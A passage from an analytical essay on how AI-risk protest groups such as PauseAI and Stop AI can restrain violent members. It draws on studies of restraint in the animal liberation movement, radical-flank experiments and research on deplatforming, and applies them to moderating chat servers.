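Mann also described an odd friendship with a hunt in the north-west of England. Hunt saboteurs, who disrupt hunts to save the animals, had fought with this hunt for years. Eventually some of the hunters decided that trying to beat everyone up was stupid, and Mann could turn up alone without being attacked. One or two hunters bought him drinks afterwards, and one gave him the dates of future meets by phone. At other hunts, sometimes only a few dozen miles away, the violence went on. *How the "Internal Brakes" on Violent Escalation Work and Fail* (Busher, Holbrook and Macklin, 2021) suggests that the calm sustained itself, because saboteurs who expected no trouble didn't bring a crowd for protection, and without a crowd there was less trouble.

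AI risk groups have an advantage here because many of their members know people in the industry. PauseAI says that its chief executive and many of its staff and volunteers are engineers who used to work in it. It is harder for members to treat everyone at an AI company as an enemy when some of their own colleagues come from the industry.

The pause movement is divided over how harshly to speak of its opponents. PauseAI publicly ended its endorsement of Holly Elmore's PauseAI US, partly on the grounds that attacking people's character is incompatible with a commitment to nonviolence. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* objected strongly. One called it absurd to treat criticism of character as a kind of violence, because people need to judge each other's character to know whom to trust. Eliezer Yudkowsky said that in PauseAI's position he would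 be frantic to cut ties too, but declined to endorse every reason it gave. Another commenter said that Elmore had called for a "Nuremberg Trial" of all AI company employees, including safety researchers, and read this as an indirect call for state violence. Someone replied that a criminal trial is how a society is supposed to punish people without violence.

The objectors are right that a harsh judgement is not an act of violence. Members of an AI risk group should be free to say that they don't trust an executive because he broke a promise. Busher and colleagues identify a narrower brake, which is refusing to generalise about opponents. Even the ALF's founding rules told activists not to call a whole category of people evil when they had specific information. By that standard, members can criticise one person's record but shouldn't condemn everyone in the building, because a reader who believes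 the condemnation has no reason to spare anyone there. One commenter proposed that organisations stick to facts anyone can check and leave judgements of character to individuals speaking for themselves. That would keep the criticism without turning it into a slogan that thousands of members repeat.

### What a group can do and where its members argue

Organisational brakes come from the skills and equipment a group builds up. If it trains stewards, buys megaphones and learns how parliaments work, its members will use these when something goes wrong. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), an attendee's account of a gathering of pause campaigners, describes lobbying practice, sign-making and meetings with congressional staff. Participants asked Congress for a treaty with China and for a bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act. Smaller goals like the bill are another brake. The British National Party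 (BNP) postponed revolution to win council seats, and so had to care what voters thought. A group that will accept only a worldwide ban has fewer chances to succeed, and its members have less reason to stay on good terms with legislators.

The animal liberation magazine Arkangel restrained militants in a different way. Some of the more militant activists started it in 1989, ostensibly to unite the movement, but moderates used its pages to argue against violent tactics and to criticise attacks after they happened. When bombs went off in Bristol in 1989 and 1990, one of them under a scientist's car, letter writers expressed shock and disgust, as did some people in the Animal Liberation Front (ALF). Militants who would never have attended a moderate group's meeting came across these objections in a magazine they considered their own.

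Busher and colleagues say Arkangel's impact is hard to discern. In their 2021 paper they note that nobody used that type of device again, and suggest that condemnation straight after an attack may be important in shaping what happens next. But in their longer report they also record that three years later, in 1993, a group calling itself the Justice Department claimed 31 attacks, followed by about 100 in 1994, many of them letter bombs. Condemnation may have put activists off one tactic, but it did not stop the most determined from finding another.

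LessWrong is the closest thing to Arkangel for people concerned about AI risk. In the thread about PauseAI US, supporters and critics of confrontation argued at length and read each other's reasons. The site works less well for Stop AI, whose members have few ties to it. A debate that only moderates attend puts no pressure on anyone else, so organisers who want debate to restrain confrontational activists would have to argue in places where those activists already spend their time.

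### How brakes fail

In the 2021 paper, Busher and colleagues describe four ways brakes produce restraint, though each can fail. Members make rules and punish people who break them, change how others see the struggle, decline to acquire the means for violence, or give someone a way to back out without losing face.

Many rules against violence are conditional. Leaders say that violence would be justified as a last resort or in self-defence, but that the time has not come. This holds a group together, because militants can stay without giving up their principles. But they also learn what would release them from the rule. Al-Muhajiroun, a British network that supported jihad, long avoided illegal activity at home so that it could keep preaching. Once Islamic State declared a caliphate, members decided the situation had changed and embraced the caliphate's violence.

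The safe rule against violence has no conditions. A conditional rule would be especially dangerous in an AI risk group, because members expect conditions to change. A frightened member who is told "not while there's still time" may decide next month that time has run out, even though the phrase sounds like a call for patience. A member told "not as long as democracy is working" may decide that it has stopped working.

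A norm against violence is also weaker when members define violence narrowly. Mann wrote that he objected so much to violence that he had joined the Animal Liberation Front, but he meant violence against living things. Damage to objects did not trouble him at all. Activists who shared his definition could set fire to property and still consider themselves nonviolent, and some thought the same of threats and harassment.

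Members can also get around a group's ban on violence by acting under another name. In 1981 Lee wrote that the ALF should keep its policy against violence for tactical reasons, but that people were free to start new groups, under other names, that allowed violence towards "animal abusers". Several of the worst attacks were later carried out under such names, sometimes by one person working almost alone. Busher and colleagues therefore ask whether disowning violence reduces it or only moves it under another name. They lean toward thinking it does some good, because attacks on people remained rare for decades after Lee wrote this.

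### When a campaign stops winning

Loss of hope can weaken restraint across a whole campaign. *The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign* (Ellefsen and Busher, 2020) follows one such campaign from 1999 to 2014. The campaign tried to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, then the world's largest contract animal-testing company, by pressuring the firms that did business with it. More than 250 companies cut their ties with Huntingdon.

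The early phase was less violent than the 1980s and 1990s, when militants had sent letter bombs. Many of them now joined a shared effort that used protest camps, blockades and noisy demonstrations, alongside intimidation and property damage. It seemed to be working, and one activist remembered people "thinking for the first time that the movement can win". By early 2001 the target was close to bankruptcy, so worse violence looked unnecessary.

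An American investment firm rescued the company in January 2001. In February attackers beat its managing director outside his home. The main campaign organisation condemned the assault, but some well-known figures in the wider movement would not. The Bank of England stepped in to support the company that July, and later that year a court jailed the campaign's three founders. Threatening visits to company directors' homes rose from 10 in 2003 to 32 in the first three months of 2004, according to the pharmaceutical industry's figures. Optimism faded at the same time as the state cracked down, so the study cannot separate their effects.

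Even at its worst, nobody in the campaign killed anyone. Ellefsen and Busher distinguish restraint that depends on circumstances from restraint that is part of how members understand their campaign, which they take for granted and so rarely discuss. A related campaign suggests how strong the second kind can be. In 2004 activists stole the remains of a farm owner's mother-in-law from her grave to make the farm stop breeding guinea pigs. The farm gave in, but the theft revolted the public and many activists, and nobody did it again. One veteran called it a master stroke in the short term and a public relations disaster in the long term.

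The evidence is limited. The researchers interviewed twenty organisers in 2013 and 2014, more than a decade after the campaign's hopeful early years, and did not ask them directly about restraint. Most of the organisers worked on the public side of the campaign. People who look back on a defeat may also remember its beginning as more hopeful and gentler than it was.

Still, the pattern fits what happened to Sam Kirchner, who told a colleague that nonviolence was over for him while complaining of slow progress. AI risk groups grew very quickly in 2026, and growth makes members feel they are winning. The more worrying months come after a bill fails or a friendly politician breaks a promise. Organisers can't prevent such defeats, but they can plan a meal or a round of phone calls for the week after a vote, when some members will be wondering whether their work was worthwhile.

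### Two forms of nonviolence

PauseAI and Stop AI both forbid violence, but they differ on which actions they allow. PauseAI counts property damage as violence and allows only lawful protest. Its protesters promise to obey the law, avoid verbal and physical aggression, and report threatening behaviour.

PauseAI US volunteers sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. After OpenAI's lockdown, the group said that it vets protest signs and sometimes rejects those with words or images, such as blood, that someone could take as suggesting violence. It also bans exaggeration and figures of speech that could sound like a threat. One volunteer's job is to make sure nobody blocks the pavement.

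Stop AI breaks the law openly and accepts the consequences, in a tradition that includes the British climate movement Extinction Rebellion. Under Extinction Rebellion's *Rebel Code*, participants in its actions agree to no violence, "physical or verbal", no weapons and no masks, and the organisers may ask anyone who breaks the agreement to leave.

PauseAI's boundary is easier to enforce because it's usually clear whether an act is legal, so a steward doesn't need to debate with a volunteer whether a smashed window hurts anybody. Counting property damage as violence also rules out the reasoning ALF members used to convince themselves that arson was acceptable. If nobody in a group jokes about burning things down, a serious remark about doing so will be easier to notice.

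The early years of the Huntingdon campaign are the best argument for Stop AI's approach of open civil disobedience. Sit-ins and blockades gave some militants an outlet for their anger, and for a while those militants did less damage than before. Masks and secrecy may be a better warning sign than lawbreaking. Someone who locks a door in daylight and waits for the police has accepted that others will judge the act, unlike someone who acts secretly at night. Wynd Kaufmyn of Stop AI, who went to jail for locking OpenAI's doors, acted openly in this way. The argument has limits, because the Huntingdon campaign also included masked arsonists, and some of its organisers took part in both open and secret actions.

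Conduct rules are easier to apply to a new volunteer than to a founder. PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* tells members to take concerns about senior leaders to an outside adviser, but the page still lists the adviser's name as "to be confirmed". Filling the post should be a priority because the closest comparable case involved a co-founder of a neighbouring organisation.

### Strict rules and the people they push out

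Before Stop AI existed, Kirchner ran protests under the name No AGI. PauseAI US organised one with him outside OpenAI's offices on 12 February 2024, under its own strict rules. Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted to take illegal actions, such as chaining themselves to the doors. PauseAI's leaders would not allow this, and the dispute led the pair to found Stop AI. In a 2024 Stop AI press release quoted by WIRED, Kirchner argued that PauseAI seemed radical only to people in AI and technology, and that stopping AGI altogether was not radical to the general public.

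The rules served their purpose, because when Kirchner allegedly turned violent, PauseAI could truthfully say that it had refused to let him break the law. But the split may also have left him with fewer people who could talk him down. In the animal liberation movement, factions tended to become more militant as they lost contact with everyone else. Still, PauseAI could hardly have let him break its rules in order to keep him.

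Expelling a militant group may make it more violent. The British National Party (BNP) had set up a group called Combat 18 to protect its events from anti-fascists. When the party turned to elections, its leaders banned Combat 18, which then became more violent because the party's moderates had lost any influence over it. Busher and colleagues say the ban arguably backfired. Combat 18 later broke down in internal feuds that ended with some members murdering another. In the animal movement, two organisations evicted the Animal Liberation Front's supporters' group from their premises and post box in 1984, partly because it supported personal intimidation. Attacks on scientists' homes followed in 1985. But the evictions were a response to militancy that was already growing, so the order of events is weak evidence that they caused the attacks.

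Keeping someone has costs as well, which depend on how many people he can influence. Let a be the chance that he attacks someone if he stays, b the chance if the group expels him, and c the total extra chance that people he has influenced do so. Expelling him lowers the overall risk when

a + c > b

Suppose, using invented numbers, that expelling a militant member raises his risk of committing violence from 1% to 2%. Keeping him is then safer only if he adds less than one percentage point to everyone else's risk combined. That limit averages a quarter of a point each in a circle with four other people, but less than a thousandth of a point each on a server with 1,500 members. Nobody could measure the real numbers. Keeping him also helps him only if someone is engaging with him. Friends in a small group may do that every week, but on an open server there may be no one doing it, in which case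 a ban removes very little support.

A group can expel someone and still stay in contact with him. It can take away his role, access to money and audience, and ask one person he trusts to keep phoning him. PauseAI's code also allows a temporary suspension while organisers look into a complaint, without deciding that anyone is at fault. This gives everyone a few days to calm down before organisers take a step that is hard to reverse.

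Stop AI tried something like this. By its own account, organisers met Kirchner later on the day of the alleged assault, and he accepted responsibility and agreed to say so publicly. They expelled him but stayed in touch until the evening before he disappeared. Their public statement told him "We care about you" and added that, as far as they knew, he had not yet crossed a line he couldn't come back from. This assurance offered him a way to stop without being humiliated, which is the fourth of Busher and colleagues' mechanisms. It was probably the most useful sentence in the statement, because someone who believes his life is already over has less to lose.

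Readers disagreed about this line in the statement. One wrote that Kirchner must never work on AI again in any capacity, while another took the line to mean only that he hadn't yet hurt anyone. He could satisfy both by returning to his friends but not to the movement. But the statement closed with the slogan "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One commenter rightly thought this badly out of place on a day when hundreds of people were afraid of being attacked. A private appeal to a missing friend and a public warning to frightened strangers need different wording, so they are better sent separately.

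### Experiments on radical flanks

A radical flank is the part of a movement that uses or favours more confrontational tactics than the rest. Experiments suggest that these tactics don't always hurt the whole movement, which complicates the strategic argument against violence.

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which participants learned about either moderate protests or extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. One design used a fictional article about a protest group. The movements included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. In all six experiments, participants supported the movement less when it used extreme tactics. In five, they also became less supportive of its central cause, largely regardless of their previous politics. The best-fitting explanation was that participants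 saw the extreme acts as immoral and so identified less with the protesters.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested how one faction's tactics and demands affect support for a moderate faction in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one on animal rights and one on climate. In each, all participants read the same description of a moderate faction, while the tactics and demands of a second faction varied. Support for the moderates rose when the second faction used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, but not when it only made radical demands. The researchers attributed the increase to contrast, since the moderates looked more reasonable beside a faction that used radical tactics.

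Taken together, the experiments do not fully refute the argument for violence, though they seem to. An attacker might accept that the public will hate him and his group, but conclude that his sacrifice will make PauseAI look respectable. A member who has heard only that violence always backfires could find the 2022 paper in a few minutes and feel that the organisers had misled him.

There are good objections to his argument. One is that the effect could be too small to matter. If the two experiments were the same size and each compared two equal halves, each would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.15 standard deviations, so a statistically clear result could reflect a small shift in opinion. The participants were also reading about strangers online, and the researchers asked for their views immediately afterwards. Nobody has shown that such a shift lasts for years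 or leads to votes for a treaty.

The contrast also depends on people seeing two separate factions, and the researchers told participants which group was which. After the attack on Altman's home, journalists wrote about the suspect's account on PauseAI's server, and hostile commentators blamed everyone who warns about extinction. In that setting the public may see one movement with an arsonist in it rather than separate moderate and radical groups, and then the results of the 2020 experiments apply to the whole movement. Neither study tested lawmakers or company employees, whose cooperation a pause would need, and they may react more strongly than an online panel.

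In the 2022 experiments, an ambitious agenda didn't increase support for the moderate group. This matters for PauseAI US, which has said that most of its positive impact will probably come from making more moderate safety measures seem possible. One commenter in the LessWrong thread defended Elmore's bluntness as a case of the same effect. The researchers measured support for a group, not a policy, so PauseAI US could still be right that asking for a full pause makes a weaker law easier to pass, but these experiments don't show that it does.

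An attack would probably turn people against whoever they connect with it and might slightly improve the image of others, but nobody can predict or control which groups would be hurt or helped. That makes violence a terrible bet strategically, though organisers tend to claim more certainty than this argument supports. Restraint therefore has to depend mainly on the unconditional moral rule that members don't hurt people.

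## What removing posts, members and groups does

Organisers with an unconditional rule against violence still have to decide what to do when someone ignores it or argues against it. On a chat server, they can delete a post, warn, suspend or ban its author, or close the channel where he wrote it. Most of the evidence comes from large platforms, which have taken similar measures against hate groups on a much bigger scale. Researchers use the term "deplatforming" for an online service's removal of a person, a group or a whole forum.

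### How removal might help or backfire

The simplest benefit is that fewer people see the material. If a moderator deletes Ruth's post about sabotage within an hour, perhaps ten people have read it instead of four hundred, and Owen's friend never sees forty of them applaud. Removing a group can also shrink its audience. Britain First, a British far-right group, had more than 1.8 million Facebook followers when the company banned it in 2018. It moved to the messaging service Telegram and to Gab, a social network with almost no moderation, but Mitts (2021) notes in *Banned* that it attracted fewer followers there.

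Removal also makes it harder for people who approve of violence to find each other. It shows everyone else that the group is serious about its rules, but only if they notice the enforcement. When a post silently disappears, nobody learns this except perhaps its author.

The risks mostly concern the person who has to leave. Once he has gone, the people who knew him can't notice that he is getting worse, and he may move to a place where nobody argues with him. He may also feel wronged and hold his views more firmly. Mitts cites research on China by Roberts, who found that people whose posts the authorities censored were more likely than others to seek out the forbidden information and to mobilise against the government.

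These risks probably matter more for an AI risk group than for Facebook. Reducing members' exposure to someone is most useful when that person recruits for violence, and nobody has shown that recruiters played any part in the known AI cases. A volunteer group therefore has less to gain from a ban than a platform with many propagandists does, and by banning a frightened person it may lose touch with them.

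### People who stayed on the platform

Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums, closed a forum devoted to mocking fat people in June 2015 and a racist one that August. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) matched each of 25,558 regular users of the two forums with another Reddit user with a similar account age, score and number of posts, then compared how often the two groups used hateful words typical of the forums. Before the bans, the forums' users wrote far more of these words than their matches. Afterwards, the gap shrank by 91% for users of the first forum and 81% for users of the second.

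About 21% of the users of the forum about fat people stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of the similar users they were matched with. Those who stayed moved into other forums, where neither they nor the existing members used significantly more hateful words than before. Copycat forums appeared within days, but Reddit closed them or they became inactive.

The falls of 81% and 91% exaggerate how much people changed, because the earlier figures include what they wrote inside the banned forums. Suppose a man writes half his posts in a forum that is later banned, where he uses 18 slurs per hundred posts, and half elsewhere, where he uses two per hundred. His overall rate is ten per hundred. After the ban, only his posts elsewhere remain, so his rate drops to two per hundred, a fall of 80%, although he writes there exactly as he did before.

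In June 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 forums at once but did not suspend their users. In *Can hate speech be banned online?*, Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) compared about 189,000 of these users with the rest of Reddit, using some 1.8 billion comments and leaving out the banned forums. In the forums that stayed open, the affected users wrote about 20% fewer slurs per comment. Most of the drop remained when the researchers compared them with other people in the same discussion, so most of it did not come from stricter moderators or a change of subject.

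Slur use took about ten weeks to level off after it began to fall. Di Lizia and Shevchenko think people had been carrying the habits of the banned forums into the rest of the site and slowly lost them. Unlike the 2017 study, theirs found no sign that users left Reddit in greater numbers, and the most active users commented more elsewhere. Members of the banned forums did not regroup on the site. They replied to each other more often for a week, probably to complain about the ban, but the increase did not last. The researchers counted only slurs on a list, so they would have missed users who switched to coded insults.

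Facebook has removed the leaders and core members of hate organisations while leaving their followers alone. *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) studied six of these operations, each of which removed several hundred people at once. The study sampled 26,359 followers and compared those whose organisation had already lost its leaders with those whose organisation had not yet been targeted. The dates depended on when investigators finished gathering evidence, so it is unlikely that a change among the followers triggered the removals. Followers had been seeing an average of 4.9 hateful posts a day, and after a removal they saw nearly half a post fewer, a fall of about a tenth. They also posted slightly less hate, but only because they posted less of everything.

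These averages include a backlash among the followers who had seen the most posts from the leaders. They began viewing and posting more hateful content and engaging more with each other, but within two months they too had dropped below their earlier level. Thomas and Wahedi both worked for Meta, which owns Facebook, and could not see what anyone did on other sites. They argue that the backlash suggests people could not easily follow their leaders elsewhere, since those who could would have had less reason to stay and complain.

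### People who moved elsewhere

Some groups leave a platform together. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studies two Reddit communities that set up their own websites after Reddit restricted or banned them. One was for Donald Trump's supporters and the other for "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. The study uses more than six million posts from the 120 days before and after each move.

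Both communities shrank after the move. Daily posts fell by 55% among Trump's supporters and by 73% among the incels, and fewer newcomers arrived. The average person on the new sites posted more than the average person had on Reddit, apparently because the more active members moved rather than because members became more fanatical. The researchers traced 8,937 people who kept the same username, and found that they had been unusually active on Reddit and mostly posted less after the move.

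Posts changed in only one of the communities. Software rated about 32% more of the posts by the traced Trump supporters as severely toxic, and these users wrote "we" more often, which the researchers treat as a sign of stronger group identity. Toxicity among the incels did not change significantly.

A smaller, angrier community could be better or worse than a larger, milder one. Among posts that mentioned the Trump supporters' usual enemies, the toxic share rose by 42% right after the move. If the same was true of all their posts, the number of toxic posts still fell by about a third (0.45 × 1.42 = 0.64), so bystanders would come across less abuse. But violence may depend more on a few very angry people than on the total amount of abuse. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say it is still unclear how their signals relate to real-world harm.

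Counting posts can also miss people who only read. In January 2021 Parler, a social network popular with the American right, went offline for about a month after the companies it depended on cut it off. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* used Nielsen's records of what panels of Americans browsed, so it included people who never posted. Parler's users spent more time on similar sites, and their total activity on fringe social media did not fall significantly.

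A campaign against a single hate forum had a more mixed result, according to a study that HackerNoon reposted. Activity and traffic fell by about half. Around 87% of the casual users left, but half of the core members stayed, and newcomers attracted by the controversy grew more toxic over their first few weeks. Thomas and Wahedi also found that the least involved people were the easiest to influence. These findings are discouraging for an AI risk group, where the concern is committed members rather than casual readers.

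Few studies follow people after a platform bans them. For one of them, Mitts identified 30,444 people who used the same name on Twitter and Gab. Twitter suspended 2,200 of them between September 2020 and February 2021, and 745 of those were active on Gab during the study. Their average score on a ten-point index of hateful content rose from 2.62 before the suspension to 3.08 over the next 90 days, an increase of 17%.

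Those months included a presidential election and the riot at the US Capitol, and hate was rising across Gab. Hate from the suspended users rose 0.45 points more over the first 30 days, and 0.30 more over 90, than hate from Gab users who had posted similar amounts of it but kept their Twitter accounts. Compared with everyone who kept an account, the extra rise over 90 days was 0.15 points, which could easily be chance. The study also doesn't cover the two thirds of suspended users who were not active on Gab. Some may have calmed down, and others may have gone to places nobody was monitoring.

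Grievance seems to be part of the explanation. In a comparison described by the political science site Good Authority, people banned from Twitter were more than twice as likely as similar users to express anger on Gab about moderation. Banned users may also be more committed to their new platform. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) found that people banned from Twitter posted much the same things on its rival Gettr as people who used both sites, but were more likely to stay there.

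Organised groups choose their platforms quite carefully. Tamar Mitts's 2025 book *Safe Havens for Hate* tracks 114 militant and hate organisations across 67 platforms. Olaizola Rosenblat (2025) explains in *Whack-a-Mole No More* that these organisations look for sites that tolerate them but still have a large audience. They also adapt, as when followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory gathered on Twitter under the harmless-sounding slogan "Save the Children". When several platforms tighten their rules together, groups find it harder to keep official accounts, but supporters spread their material unofficially.

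Mitts judged how strict each platform was by counting the kinds of content its written rules prohibited, but Olaizola Rosenblat objects that platforms often don't enforce their rules. The data also leave out WhatsApp and gaming platforms. There is little research on private chat, partly because reading private messages raises ethical problems. An expelled volunteer who starts a group chat with three friends would not appear in any of these studies.

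The effect of removing people also depends on where they can go next. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) points out that when Reddit banned the forum about fat people in 2015, its rival Voat was tiny and had no active community. By the time Reddit banned QAnon forums in 2018, Voat had several of its own. People who leave an AI risk group now have more places to go too. When Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter fell out with PauseAI, there was no group more confrontational than PauseAI for them to join, so they founded Stop AI. The next person to fall out with PauseAI could join Stop AI, which renounces violence, or one of the many chats that do not renounce it.

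### From platforms to volunteers

These studies counted slurs, toxic posts or website visits, not violence. Those counts are poor proxies for violence in AI risk groups. Someone who fears extinction from AI could plan an attack without writing a slur, and PauseAI said that none of Moreno-Gama's 34 messages contained an explicit call to violence.

One study of moderation, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz's *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, does include crime. It examined a 2017 German law that fines large platforms for failing to remove hateful posts. Di Lizia and Shevchenko cite it for the finding that the law made Twitter less toxic. The study also estimated that hate crimes against refugees fell by about 1% for each standard deviation of far-right social media use, so even a place two standard deviations above average would have seen a fall of only about 2%.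 This makes it plausible that less online hate means slightly less violence across a whole country, but it can't show what one moderator achieves by removing one person.

The studies also differ in whose behaviour they tracked, which affects what a volunteer group can learn from them.

| Study | What the platform removed | Whose behaviour researchers measured | Nearest equivalent in an AI risk group |
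|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekharan and colleagues; Di Lizia and Shevchenko | Whole forums | The forums' users, who kept their accounts | Closing a channel |
| Thomas and Wahedi | Leaders and core members | The followers they left behind | Expelling an influential member |
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Whole forums that moved together | The people who moved | A faction leaving to start its own server |
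| Mitts (2021) | Individual accounts | The banned people, on another site | Permanently banning one member |

The Reddit results are an argument against banning a member who has started to doubt nonviolence. Reddit closed forums where hatred was normal, and their users spent more time in forums where it wasn't. Banning someone from PauseAI's server removes him from a place where nearly everyone rejects violence, and the people he meets next may not. If people pick up the habits of those around them, as Di Lizia and Shevchenko suggest, a member with doubts should keep seeing people who believe in nonviolence.

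Removing an influential member who argues for violence is different, because he affects the people around him. Thomas and Wahedi's results suggest that removing such a person helps his audience. Their study did not cover what happened to the leaders Facebook removed, who may well have got worse. An organiser who expels someone has to consider both the remaining members and the person expelled. Mitts found that the people Twitter suspended posted more hate on Gab for at least a month or two.

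Mitts's result may not fully apply to a volunteer banned by PauseAI. The people she studied already had accounts on Gab, where they found an audience that shared their resentment of Twitter. The volunteer might find nobody who shares his grievance, which would leave him without that encouragement but more alone. He would also lose people who knew him, whereas a banned Twitter user mostly loses strangers. A small group can ease that loss better than Twitter can, because someone can phone him.

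### Posted rules, warnings and explanations

Milder measures than removal are easier for a small group to copy, and the evidence for some of them is stronger because researchers can assign them at random. In an experiment published in 2019, J. Nathan Matias randomly chose which of 2,190 discussions on Reddit's science forum would open with a notice of the forum's rules. In discussions with the notice, the share of newcomers who followed the rules was more than eight percentage points higher, and about 70% more newcomers took part. The notice seems to have reassured people who would otherwise have expected abuse, although some organisers worry that displaying rules makes a group look unfriendly.

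The science forum's rules dealt with things like jokes and insults, not with people considering arson. But a server can use the same method by pinning its rules to the top of each new thread. It could also run its own experiment by pinning them to half the threads, since a growing group may take in enough newcomers within weeks to detect a fall in rule-breaking from 10% to 5%.

Warnings can also briefly reduce hateful language. In *Short of Suspension* (2021), Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues sent messages to Twitter users who followed a recently suspended account, warning that hateful language could get them suspended too. Recipients used up to 10% less of it over the following week, and the most politely worded messages may have worked better. These warnings came from strangers. A warning from a moderator the member has met might have more effect, though nobody seems to have tested that.

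Removing a single post can change what its author does next. Di Lizia and Shevchenko mention a Facebook study in which Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West compared users whose posts an automated system scored just above the threshold for action with users whose posts scored just below it. Those just above the threshold broke the rules less often for a while. Posts on either side of the threshold are nearly identical, so the comparison is almost as good as an experiment.

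Telling people why their post was removed also seems to help. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert examined 32 million Reddit posts in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019) and found that users who received an explanation were less likely to have another post removed later. Explanations from a human worked no better than those from a bot. Moderators may have given explanations to the users who seemed most willing to listen, which would produce the same pattern. Still, an explanation takes a minute and makes a removal look less arbitrary. Mitts told Wang (2025), in *How Extremist Groups Navigate the Online Ecosystem*, that mistaken removals can cause a backlash among users who feel unfairly treated. A small group will make such mistakes too, especially if it relies on alarming keywords that most of its harmless members also use.

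Reddit can quarantine a forum, a measure between a warning and a ban. The site hides the forum from search results and warns visitors before they enter, but existing members can carry on. *Hate speech, Censorship, and Freedom of Speech* (2022) reports that Reddit had extended quarantines to Holocaust denial forums by 2018. Chandrasekharan's team later studied two quarantined forums and found that far fewer newcomers joined, but existing members' racist and misogynistic language did not change. Organisers of a chat server can similarly hide a troubled channel from new members. This would keep the channel from influencing newcomers, but organisers would need another way to reach the people already in it.

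### What a moderator can conclude

A warning is a sensible first response to an ambiguous remark or a first breach of the rules. It works best when it is private and polite, and gives the rule and the reason for it. In every study that counts posts, a user who falls silent after a warning looks like a success, but silence doesn't necessarily mean the warning worked. Moreno-Gama also went quiet on Stop AI's forum after learning that talk of violence would get him banned. If a member who has said something worrying stops posting after a warning, a moderator should get in touch.

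None of these studies tested temporary bans, so the case for them rests on common sense. A suspension of a week or two gives everyone time to calm down and, unlike a permanent ban, lets the person come back. The moderator should tell him when the suspension ends and whom he can talk to in the meantime. Otherwise, a frightened person who has just lost his main source of company may conclude that the group doesn't want him.

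The evidence for permanent bans is strongest when a member uses an audience to argue for violence. Organisers should then expect trouble from his friends. On Facebook, the backlash came from the people closest to the removed leaders and lasted less than two months, so organisers should talk to the banned member's friends and keep checking on them for about that long. A permanent ban also makes sense when a member threatens others, because they have a right to feel safe whatever the effect on him. The studies offer little support for banning a lonely member with no followers who has said something dark, since there is hardly any audience to protect.

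Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recommend that platforms ban a toxic community before it is large enough to survive on its own, because the ban slows its growth. By the same reasoning, organisers can more easily deal with three people who have started praising arson in a side channel than with thirty. But they will have weaker evidence if they act early, which is a good reason to begin with a conversation or a warning.

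Of these measures, the Reddit studies best support closing a channel, provided its members stay on the server. If people in one channel compete to sound hopeless or violent, closing it breaks up that setting without removing anyone from the group. But on Reddit, people who wanted to regroup had to do it in public, where the site could close their new forums. On a chat server, they can open a private group in a minute without moderators knowing. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) found that talk of moving doesn't always match activity at the destination, so moderators can't tell how many members will leave, or have left, from how much they talk about it. Moderators can reduce the risk of members regrouping in private by explaining why they are closing the channel and inviting its regulars, by name, into another one.

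A platform might also one day remove a whole AI risk group. Discord could shut down PauseAI's server if another attacker turned out to have an account there, as Moreno-Gama did. That would scatter well over a thousand people who had done nothing wrong and give the angriest of them a real grievance. The organisers who could calm them down would have no way to reach them unless they had already collected members' email addresses.

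## Rules for talking about violence

Ruth wrote on a forum that anyone who sabotaged the labs would be doing right. She threatened nobody, but the moderators have to decide what to do with her argument. They could delete the post and ban her, leave it up for other members to rebut, or hide it from the public and keep a copy. People who run forums where AI risk comes up have disagreed about this since 2012.

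### The 2012 proposal

In 2012, a LessWrong user openly advocated violence against specific people. In response, Yudkowsky (2012), in *New censorship against hypothetical violence*, proposed letting moderators delete any post that advocated or "asked about" violence against identifiable real people or groups, along with replies that repeated the details. Posts about violence against aliens or the imaginary victims in trolley problems could stay.

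Yudkowsky thought that talking about violence made it more likely and hurt the site's reputation. He also argued that such posts were hardly ever useful, because discussing a bad criminal plan promotes a bad idea, and if the plan is somehow good, announcing it publicly ruins it. A commenter answered that people discuss plans because they don't yet know whether they are good. That is a reasonable defence of someone like Ruth, who may have to say a bad idea aloud before anyone can correct it, but not of someone who already has a plan.

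Yudkowsky also wanted a rule he could point to when critics claimed that his ideas implied attacking AI researchers. One commenter doubted that deleting comments would convince these critics, and gave the example of a blogger who is vaguely suspected of antisemitism and whose reader posts a comment calling for Jews to be killed. Readers would learn what the blogger thinks if he left the comment up and carefully explained why it was wrong, but not if he silently deleted it. Another commenter warned that people overrate forbidden arguments because they assume moderators wouldn't bother to remove a weak one.

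Other objections concerned the word "violence", since wars and taxes rest on force and communists call for revolution. One user asked what the proposal would have forbidden 250, 100 and 50 years earlier. Someone replied that even an abolitionist society would have been wise to stop its members from shouting in the town square about their plans to free slaves. Yudkowsky said he would delete a question about compelling an AI researcher "by all means necessary" to keep research from the military, and other users then argued over whether the phrase implied violence. One commenter saw no need for a rule, because the original poster had withdrawn the post after other users criticised it.

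### The 2026 dispute

By 2026 LessWrong's moderators were much more permissive than Yudkowsky had proposed. Oliver Habryka, who leads them, had written that anyone thinking of doing something crazy should post about it on the site and read the counter-arguments. In May, a month after the attack on Altman's home, Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on AI risk, published a long objection on LessWrong. Samin had earlier shared a screenshot on X of a violent LessWrong comment, and by his account Habryka then banned him from everywhere he could except LessWrong.

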